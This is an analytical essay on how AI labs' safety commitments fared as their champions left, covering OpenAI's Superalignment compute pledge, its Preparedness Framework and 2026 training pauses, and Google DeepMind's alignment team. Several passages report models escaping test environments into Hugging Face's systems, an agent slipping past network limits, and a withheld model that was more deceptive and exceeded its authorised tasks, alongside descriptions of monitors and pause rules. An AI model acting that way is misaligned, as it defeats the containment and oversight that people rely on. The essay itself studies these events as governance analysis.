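Sutskever's formal exit in May 2024 is the weakest explanation for the team's lack of compute, since he had already been absent for about six months and executives were turning down the team's requests before he left. But his departure and Leike's did end the team. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

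Sutskever's loss of influence in November 2023 is a more likely cause of the worsening shortage. Five of Kahn's six sources said the shortage worsened after the boardroom fight, and Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits that timing. The link is also plausible because the team had to secure its compute every quarter and no longer had Sutskever to argue for it.

But there is very little to compare the later months with, because OpenAI can have held at most two quarterly budget rounds between the pledge and the boardroom fight. The six sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, even when Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board. If a co-founder could not get the chips at the height of his influence, keeping him would probably not have been enough to fulfill the pledge.

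The sixth source's claim that the shortage was there from the start is compatible with the other five accounts. If the team asked for 10 units of compute and received 4 while Sutskever was there and 2 afterwards, one colleague could truthfully report that there was never enough, and another that things got worse in the winter. The sources disagree over whether the initial shortage or the later decline matters more.

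The executives' motives are also unknown. They may have refused Superalignment's requests because its advocate had left, because they distrusted a group whose leader had tried to remove Altman, or because they were refusing everyone whose work did not contribute to the next product. Kahn's sources described only how Superalignment was treated, and they were presumably sympathetic to the team.

The pledge probably never entitled the team to a definite amount of compute. The team's share probably depended on Sutskever's ability to persuade, and shrank when he could no longer do so. There is good evidence that the team never received the promised share. Sutskever's loss of influence probably made things worse, based on the accounts of five anonymous people and the general drift of Leike's posts. The promise to the team had lapsed by May 2024.

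This sequence fits two suggestions from the research on founders. The first is that losing a champion should do the most harm to a commitment that a company has yet to build up, and in November 2023 nearly all of the promised compute was still to come. The second is that structures outlast budgets, and the team kept its name and staff while its access to chips worsened. However, the structure outlasted the budget by only about six months. The case doesn't show how a new chief executive affects discretionary spending, because Altman was back within days.

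### OpenAI's answers

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and described an approach that relied much more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. This was in effect an argument against the original plan, because if researchers learn most from existing systems, reserving a large amount of compute for controlling a hypothetical superintelligence is a poor use of chips. Superalignment had also planned to experiment on existing models, so the two approaches were closer than the exchange suggested, but the joint post shifted attention to the next release.

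There was also a case for breaking up the team. OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research organisation, where they would no longer be cut off from colleagues who built the models. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* took this argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

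The argument works only if the researchers stay. By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The estimate is his alone, and Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, had resigned because he had lost trust in its leadership.

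In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). The senators had asked for the real percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, never just a specific team. Altman repeated this on X, describing a commitment of at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

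Kwon had a point about the team, since the announcement mentioned contributions from many others. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and had described the safety of current products as separate, existing work, whereas "safety efforts across the entire company" covers both. Altman's post also left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023. If his wording is taken literally, he was promising a share of a much larger total and allowing far more kinds of work to count towards that share.

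Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, Tech Brew reported. He promised only that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Altman had the most power over the pledge after November 2023, and he evidently did not share the priorities of the people who wrote it.

### How relabelling can fill a quota

Relabelling means meeting a commitment by counting work that it did not originally cover, without reallocating any compute.

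Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and spends 2 on aligning future systems, 6 on the safety of its current products and 12 on monitoring the models its own researchers use. Its safety share is 2 percent under a definition like OpenAI's in July 2023, but 20 percent if the definition includes all safety efforts across the company. By using the broader definition, the company could announce that it had met a 20 percent target without giving its alignment researchers any more compute.

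A company could adopt the broader definition in good faith, because monitoring and product safety protect people now and may turn out to matter more than it had thought. But this would not help someone who joined Superalignment for the promised compute, and an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell which kind of work is growing.

OpenAI has since published another 20 percent figure for safety, this time for the compute used to monitor its models. It expanded this monitoring in August 2026, after models it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and after a new model appeared to have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. In *Pacing model development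 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that this uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it.

That percentage can't be converted into a share of OpenAI's total compute, because the company did not disclose how much of the total it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. If monitored inference takes up 10 percent of all compute, monitoring takes up 2 percent. At the estimated rate, monitoring alone could never reach a fifth of total compute. Even if OpenAI used every chip either to run monitored models or to monitor them, each 100 units of inference would need 20 of monitoring, or about 17 percent of the combined 120.

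OpenAI did not present the monitoring as fulfilling the 2023 pledge. It said that safety and alignment work would move into its newly secured computing environments first, while many other jobs stayed paused. This is some evidence that such work can now get priority when computing capacity is scarce, though hacking by the company's own models had become an urgent problem at the time.

OpenAI gave no measured share of total compute for safety, under any definition, in its 2024 reply to the senators or its August 2026 statement. It could have released one elsewhere, but these were the most natural places for a figure, and in them it restated a promise and gave the cost of one safeguard. The original four years run until July 2027, so if the pledge is read as allowing most of the compute to come at the end, OpenAI could still claim it has time to deliver.

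### Whether a precise minimum would have held

A clearer pledge would have made it easier for the team to show a shortfall. Suppose OpenAI had promised Superalignment at least 5 percent of all chip-hours in every quarter. By the end of 2023, Leike could have compared the promise with the budget and shown executives or the board exactly how much was missing. He would have relied less on Sutskever's influence, because he would have been reporting a breach rather than asking for a favour. McGrew and Murati could still have refused him, but they would have been refusing compute that the company had publicly promised.

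AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a much higher minimum in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), calling on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Because that amount would grow with the budget, it would not become a smaller share each year, as OpenAI's promised compute did. Companies and funders could still meet the target by relabelling other work, since "safety and ethical use" can cover a great deal.

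No AI company has worked under such a rule long enough to show its effects, but India has tried a similar one for corporate social responsibility, meaning spending on causes such as education, health and the environment. Under section 135 of its Companies Act of 2013, a firm above any one of three size thresholds must aim to spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on these causes. Dharmapala and Khanna examined the results in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), using company accounts and share prices.

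The 2 percent rule is less strict than it sounds. A board that misses the target can avoid a penalty by explaining why. If it gives no acceptable explanation, the fine is 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or about $154 and $15 at the paper's exchange rate. The firm must also set up a board committee of three directors, at least one of them independent, to write a spending policy and monitor it, and explaining a failure does not excuse the firm from these duties.

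Even this mild rule seems to have increased social spending. Dharmapala and Khanna compared changes between 2012 and 2015 in firms that the rule covered and firms that it did not. They found a substantial rise among the covered firms, most clearly in the number that spent anything at all. Part of this rise may reflect changes in reporting. Most firms did not have to disclose their social spending before the rule took effect, and the study counted missing figures as zero, so a firm that had given for years without disclosing it would look like a new donor.

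The study's more troubling result concerns the 100 largest firms, whose earlier spending is better documented because India's securities regulator had made them disclose it a year in advance. Firms that had been spending less than 2 percent of profit raised their spending, while those above 2 percent cut theirs towards that minimum. Total spending rose because the increases were larger than the cuts.

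The sample of 100 firms was small, and all of them were so large that there were no similar firms exempt from the rule to compare them with. Firms that spend an unusually large amount one year also tend to spend less the next, whatever the law. Dharmapala and Khanna ran additional tests and concluded that this tendency did not seem to explain the cuts. They cautioned against assuming that the findings apply to voluntary spending in other countries.

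The reason firms would cut back is less certain. A generous firm may have spent partly to stand out, and spending sets it apart less once every firm has to do it. Or the official number may have made cuts easier to argue for inside the company. After the rule, a finance director who wanted to cut a budget of 4 percent could cite the lower figure in the law instead of having to propose and defend one.

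The second explanation is more worrying for safety work after a champion leaves. Suppose an AI company spends 12 percent of its compute on safety because a founder insists on it, and the law then sets a minimum of 5 percent. Nothing changes while the founder is there, but once the founder has left and chips are scarce, the head of products can point out that the company is spending more than twice what the law requires. The minimum prevents the founder's successor from cutting safety compute below 5 percent, but it may make the other 7 percent easier to cut.

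Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much companies already spend. If three firms of equal size spend 1, 2 and 12 percent on safety, and a minimum of 5 percent brings them all to exactly 5, their combined spending stays the same but the one large programme is gone. If they had started at 1, 2 and 6 percent, the same change would raise their combined spending by two-thirds. India's large firms evidently resembled the second group more than the first.

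The Indian case also shows how hard it is to define what counts. The government's list of eligible causes was broad, but firms could not count spending they would have done in the normal course of business. This exclusion guards against relabelling, but it also disqualified existing schemes that benefited the firm as well, and *Focus on Private Sector* (2015) warned that companies might drop them. Dharmapala and Khanna also found signs that fewer of the affected firms paid for advertising after the spending requirement took effect. Some may have been using social projects to get the publicity they used to buy, in which case part of the new spending replaced an old expense.

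Much safety work at AI companies also has commercial value. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and monitoring for hacking protects the company as well as the public. If a rule counts all such work, a company can fill its quota with things it would have done anyway, but excluding everything with commercial value gives the company a reason to neglect safety measures that customers also want. A company could address this by setting a separate minimum for research on controlling future systems, which few customers are paying for, and having someone outside the research department check the records every quarter. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI had already distinguished future systems from current products, but it did not assign anyone to check.

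## OpenAI's safety teams and Preparedness Framework after their heads left

Within two years of closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI also closed AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, two teams that each centred on one person. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written procedure for dangerous capabilities, is still in force, although three successive heads of the team that applied it have left the post. But OpenAI has rewritten the framework once and by August 2026 was rewriting it again.

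### Two teams built round a person

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would break up the team. He wrote in a farewell post that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for AGI. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree, and he added that whether the companies and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

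Brundage wanted to publish more freely and work independently of the industry. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. OpenAI does not seem to have published a headcount, so it is hard to tell how much capacity it lost. Fortune (2024) reported that the wider group working on AGI safety, which might have carried on the work, had already shrunk to about 16 people by Kokotajlo's count.

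Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that was then a month old. Altman had announced the team and its head, Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the same day that Murati said she was resigning as chief technology officer, according to Platformer. Its seven employees explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, and were also responsible for checking that the company's internal operations were consistent with it.

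OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved the staff elsewhere in the company. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI described the team as a support function and the change as routine reorganisation. Achiam became chief futurist, a job he said would involve studying how the world changes in response to AI, and left less than six months later. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, OpenAI kept a separate technical team that works on getting models to follow human intentions, so alignment research at the company continued.

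OpenAI's explanation is plausible for a group of seven whose main task was communication. It is less convincing for the work of checking whether products conflict with the mission, because people on a product team have little reason to report that their own product does.

Neither case clearly shows a team failing because its leader left. Achiam was still at OpenAI when it closed his team. AGI Readiness ended when Brundage resigned, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted under a successor. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI could release a model without waiting for either team.

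### How the Preparedness Framework works

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must finish certain tests and reviews before it releases a model. OpenAI (2023) published the first version on 18 December 2023 as a "living document" that it expected to revise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has five steps.

1. OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly cause severe harm of a new kind, if that harm would be sudden or irreversible, and if OpenAI can measure the capability. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research itself.
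2. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up a route that did not exist before.
3. Staff test the model, using automated tests that they can repeat often and slower examinations by experts. They write up the results in a report.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, judges from the report whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.
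5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The head of the Preparedness team does not make the final decision at any of these steps, so the procedure depends less on that person than Superalignment's compute depended on Sutskever. It still depends heavily on the chief executive, who appoints the advisers' leaders and can reject their advice.

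### Three heads and two versions

Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to a different research role in July 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by the time version 2 of the Preparedness Framework came out in April 2025. The post seems to have stayed empty until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro held it for about five months.

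| Head of Preparedness | Period | What OpenAI did with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | Published the first version; pledged with other companies to publish safety frameworks |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to early 2025 | Published no new version |
| Nobody, apparently | Early 2025 to February 2026 | Published version 2; planned for new models to reach High |
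| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Published a companion document on legal compliance |
| No single head | From the end of July 2026 | Rated a model Critical for the first time; began another rewrite |

OpenAI made the pledge in the table at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before it moved Mądry. In its safety update that May, it cited the Preparedness Framework as an example of what the companies had promised to publish. Dropping the framework would then have broken a promise made in front of governments and competitors. OpenAI had made no comparable promise about Mission Alignment.

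The long gap between Candela and Scandinaro is the best evidence that the procedure could run without someone in the post to champion it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) reported that in December 2025, near the end of the gap, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that each new model might pose a high cyber risk. It was also strengthening its safeguards in layers and setting up an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders. OpenAI was evidently still using the thresholds to guide its preparations, but this was the company's own account, so it does not show how thoroughly anyone tested the models.

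OpenAI produced no new version of the Preparedness Framework during Scandinaro's time in the post. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers models used inside the company only where they might get round human oversight. That limit soon looked important, because the models that attacked Hugging Face that summer were still being tested.

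OpenAI then denied reports that it had broken up the Preparedness team. It said the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget understood the only change to be that Scandinaro no longer led the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). He now studies the implications of self-improving AI, which The Next Web called a narrower and probably harder brief. Leike repeated to the Financial Times the complaint about "shiny products" that he had made when he resigned.

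### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2 as more sharply focused on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Outside readers found both improvements and retreats.

The main addition to the second version of the framework was misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, welcomed the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, which the first version had covered in one unsatisfactory sentence. It also considered the new structure more sensible. But it found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and noted that OpenAI had not stated how certain it must be that a safeguard works. Without a required level of certainty, OpenAI could accept either a filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests or one that stops 99.99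 percent.

Version 2 also changed the release rule. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if every score was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Under version 2, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a smaller retreat than it may seem, because the old scores required judgement too. But an employee who objects to a release can more easily point to a high score than show that the safeguards are insufficient.

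OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks because it judged that persuasion did not meet the new definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The first version of the framework had defined critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should still track such a power even if society needs to respond to it. Fortune (2025) cited research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, which suggests that AI can persuade people but that this is not always harmful.

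In the most criticised change, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included announcing any adjustment and first establishing that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on threats to humanity's survival, told Fortune that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, and had left this out of its list of changes.

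The empty post may not explain the looser terms, even though OpenAI published them shortly after Candela stepped away. A rewrite on this scale probably took months, in which case much of the drafting happened while he was in charge. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive for the clause about competitors, which would have existed under any head. The framework survived the loss of two heads, but it is unclear from the dates whether a third would have kept it stricter.

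### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

The first serious test came days after Scandinaro left the post. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

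In between, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The largest such run it had planned was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such costs and delays are a sign that a rule is being applied.

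The pause was only partial. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra that met the new security standards, but held back a significant number of other jobs. Version 2 called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI could argue that its new standards met this condition, but it would be judging its own compliance with a standard it had just written.

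The company introduced new monitoring rules for training runs alongside the pause. It aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the teams must pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026). This design is a promising one for surviving a change of leaders because, unlike most procedures, it makes pausing the default and requires someone to justify continuing.

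A second pause followed in September. During a training run on the 20th, an AI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation for the pause, which relied on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants also use safety cases. OpenAI's argument for this run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once the model reached the internet, the argument no longer supported continuing. Capability thresholds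 depend on what a model can do, regardless of whether a particular run is contained.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) gave more weight to outside events. OpenAI announced the pause while lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. The gap in the network was reason enough to stop the affected run, but the embarrassment may have made it easier to stop everything else.

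On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jain said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it dropped one product but lost only some weeks of sales.

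The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify them.

By 18 November OpenAI had turned some of this into rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier models are trained without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. OpenAI acknowledged that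 its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Whether the framework survived or new leaders remade it

Only the restraint in August clearly involved one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI set the Critical level for cybersecurity before Scandinaro arrived, and staff applied it after he left the post, even though this hurt the company. By that test, OpenAI kept the cybersecurity part of the commitment in substance.

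The threshold was only one cause of the August slowdown. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra's abilities, and it paused some work immediately after the attack, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. The September pause followed a containment failure. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour, for which version 2 of the framework has no separate threshold, although it calls for safeguards against misalignment in highly capable models. A company with no Preparedness Framework might well have made both September decisions.

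OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than the existing Preparedness Framework. It also told reporters that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This understates how much the framework changed in 2025, but its basic design of tracked risks, thresholds and an advisory group dates from Mądry's time.

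New leaders and outside pressure therefore probably explain more of the autumn's restraint than the framework does. Jain was new as head of safety. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and in September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. Marquis and Tilcsik describe imprinting as happening in short, impressionable periods. If the upheaval of 2026 was one of them, the rules that came out of it may be as durable as those of 2023.

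Self-interest could also explain much of it. A company about to list its shares has strong reasons to avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, and those reasons will weaken as the memory fades. If self-interest is the explanation, whether the company follows the 30-minute rule and the stage reviews in a quiet year, when a delay is expensive and nobody outside is watching, will be better evidence of its commitment than whether it followed them in the autumn of 2026.

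The framework may still have mattered in a less visible way. Staff who were worried about Astra in early August could compare test results with a published threshold, so they did not have to define an unacceptable hacking ability or persuade executives to adopt a definition during a crisis. Superalignment had no comparable standard when it asked for compute, because nobody had defined what its 20 percent meant.

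### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A written procedure also needs people willing to report bad news. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They published a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They evidently still thought the advisory group was worth appealing to.

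The three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models are doing. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him only that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang was told that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She replied that the access was left over from earlier work and that she had tried to get it removed.

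OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

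The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues, especially if the company does not disclose its reasons. Two of the three researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI lost people with first-hand knowledge of the failure its new rules are meant to prevent.

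## Google DeepMind's safety teams through the 2023 merger and the 2026 change of chief

Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind through its 2023 merger and until August 2026, which makes the lab a useful comparison with OpenAI. Its alignment team grew quickly in the first years after the merger. Google moved some of its responsible-AI staff into the lab in 2024 so that they would be near the models, then moved about 90 people out to the division that handles its lobbying, a month after Hassabis stepped back.

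The alignment researchers belong to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which looks for technical ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including systems far more capable than people, according to Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*. The 90 people belong to the AI responsibility team, which tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and studies how chatbots affect their users.

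### The alignment team and the merger

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has had a team working on the safety of AGI since 2016. By 2022 this work included two groups. The Alignment Team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team studied how to get very capable systems to do what people want even when people struggle to work out what that is.

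In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI group inside Google Research. Google presented the new unit as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", and Hassabis, in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that AI research was advancing exponentially. Google also wanted to move faster. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Alphabet's latest attempt to avoid falling behind, and quoted Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the combined team would accelerate progress.

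The merger put DeepMind's alignment researchers in a unit with many people who had never chosen to work at DeepMind, and the two groups presumably shared chips. This could have hurt the researchers, but the people who had supported safety work at DeepMind gained power in the merger. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, while Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management, according to two people who spoke to Fortune. Superalignment faced a harder test at OpenAI, because its main advocate lost a fight with the chief executive.

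After the merger, the alignment groups became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* divides the team's work into AGI alignment, which includes research on how models work internally, and frontier safety, which deals with dangerous capabilities. By its own count, the team grew 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, when it had between 30 and 50 members.

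*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) set out the lab's approach to safety in April 2025. Shane Legg, the team's executive sponsor, was one of its four authors. The leadership may have narrowed since then. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe the team as led by Rohin Shah, who was one of four leaders in 2024, though the two descriptions may not cover quite the same group. If Shah does lead alone, a single resignation would matter more now than it would have two years earlier.

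Compute seems to have been less of a problem for the DeepMind team than for Superalignment. In early 2025 the team told applicants that a lack of compute was holding back none of its projects and that it was limited much more by a lack of people. This could mean that Google was generous, or that the team had chosen research that needed few chips. The team also had a reason to describe its resources favorably, since it was recruiting. Still, no member of Superalignment seems to have made a similar claim, even when OpenAI was recruiting for that team.

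### Whether safety became a larger part of the lab

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, that Google DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022. The alignment team's two increases compound to about 90 percent over roughly 20 months. At 27 percent a year, the lab's headcount would have grown by about 49 percent in the same time.

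On these figures, the team's share of the lab rose by a little over a quarter. If it had made up 3 percent of technical staff at the start of 2023, for example, it would have made up about 3.8 percent by August 2024.

The lab may have grown faster than its average in those months, though. Zeki found that Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The team's share would have fallen if the lab had grown by more than 47 percent a year.

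The merger makes the comparison even harder because it enlarged the lab overnight. If DeepMind had 1,000 researchers and Brain added 600, an alignment team of 30 would have dropped from 3 percent of the total to 1.9 percent. At the growth rates above, it would have recovered to only about 2.4 percent by August 2024. The team's share of the merged lab could therefore have grown and still been smaller than its share of the old DeepMind. Nolan does not say in the article whether Zeki counted Brain's researchers before the merger.

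There is less evidence for the two years since. To keep pace with growth of 27 percent a year, a team of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would have needed about 48 to 81 by August 2026. Shah and Farquhar give no headcount in their July 2026 update. They describe seven areas of research, all of them hiring, and more than 70 outside pieces of work that members had advised on in two years. This shows that the team was still active, but not what share of the lab it made up.

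### How the Frontier Safety Framework spread the work

The alignment team's influence also depends on the Frontier Safety Framework. For each level of dangerous capability, the framework describes security measures, which protect a model from theft, and deployment measures, which limit what users can do with it.

Google has revised the framework several times since 2024. It added misalignment in version 2 and harmful manipulation in version 3. OpenAI, by contrast, had already removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover less severe risks and carry lighter governance obligations.

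Hassabis was chief executive throughout these revisions, so they do not show whether the framework can survive without him. But the team had to persuade many people across Google, not just Hassabis and Legg, before it could publish the first version. The framework therefore probably depends less on any one of them, though the same people could agree to weaken it.

Applying the framework also takes many teams. For the risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's main models, the alignment researchers drew on tests of whether a model understands its own situation and can act without being noticed. Partner teams contributed methods for assessing harmful manipulation and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Google would have to change several groups' work to abandon the process altogether, but it could weaken one part quite easily by moving or shrinking the group that does it.

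According to Shah and Farquhar, the framework played a key role in getting Google to develop protections well before it needed them. They give the example of probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity to catch misuse. Installing probes was complicated because they affect many parts of the system that runs Gemini, so starting early helped. Shah and Farquhar are judging their own work, but their example is a specific change to a product, which is better evidence than another published policy would be.

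Evidence that the framework had delayed a release would be stronger. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, but that three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding abilities. These delays had an ordinary commercial cause, so they are weak evidence of whether the safety process could have stopped the release.

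### The turn towards production models

The alignment team now works much more closely with the people who build Gemini. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to prefer ideas that might work for AI far more capable than people. It avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

They give three reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will soon speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. Choices made now may also shape later models. And if near-future versions of Gemini do AI research, aligning those versions is the urgent problem.

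The alignment researchers and Google's security teams have built monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally. The researchers also study which parts of Gemini's later training produce its safety properties, and look for changes that the Gemini teams can adopt.

Altman and Brockman made a similar case for learning from current models when they replied to Leike's resignation from OpenAI. At DeepMind, the safety team's own leaders made the case, and no leader who championed safety had left. A turn towards current models is therefore poor evidence on its own that a company has dropped its commitment to long-term safety. The team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had also changed direction for scientific reasons. After mostly negative results, they moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal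 activity into more readable parts.

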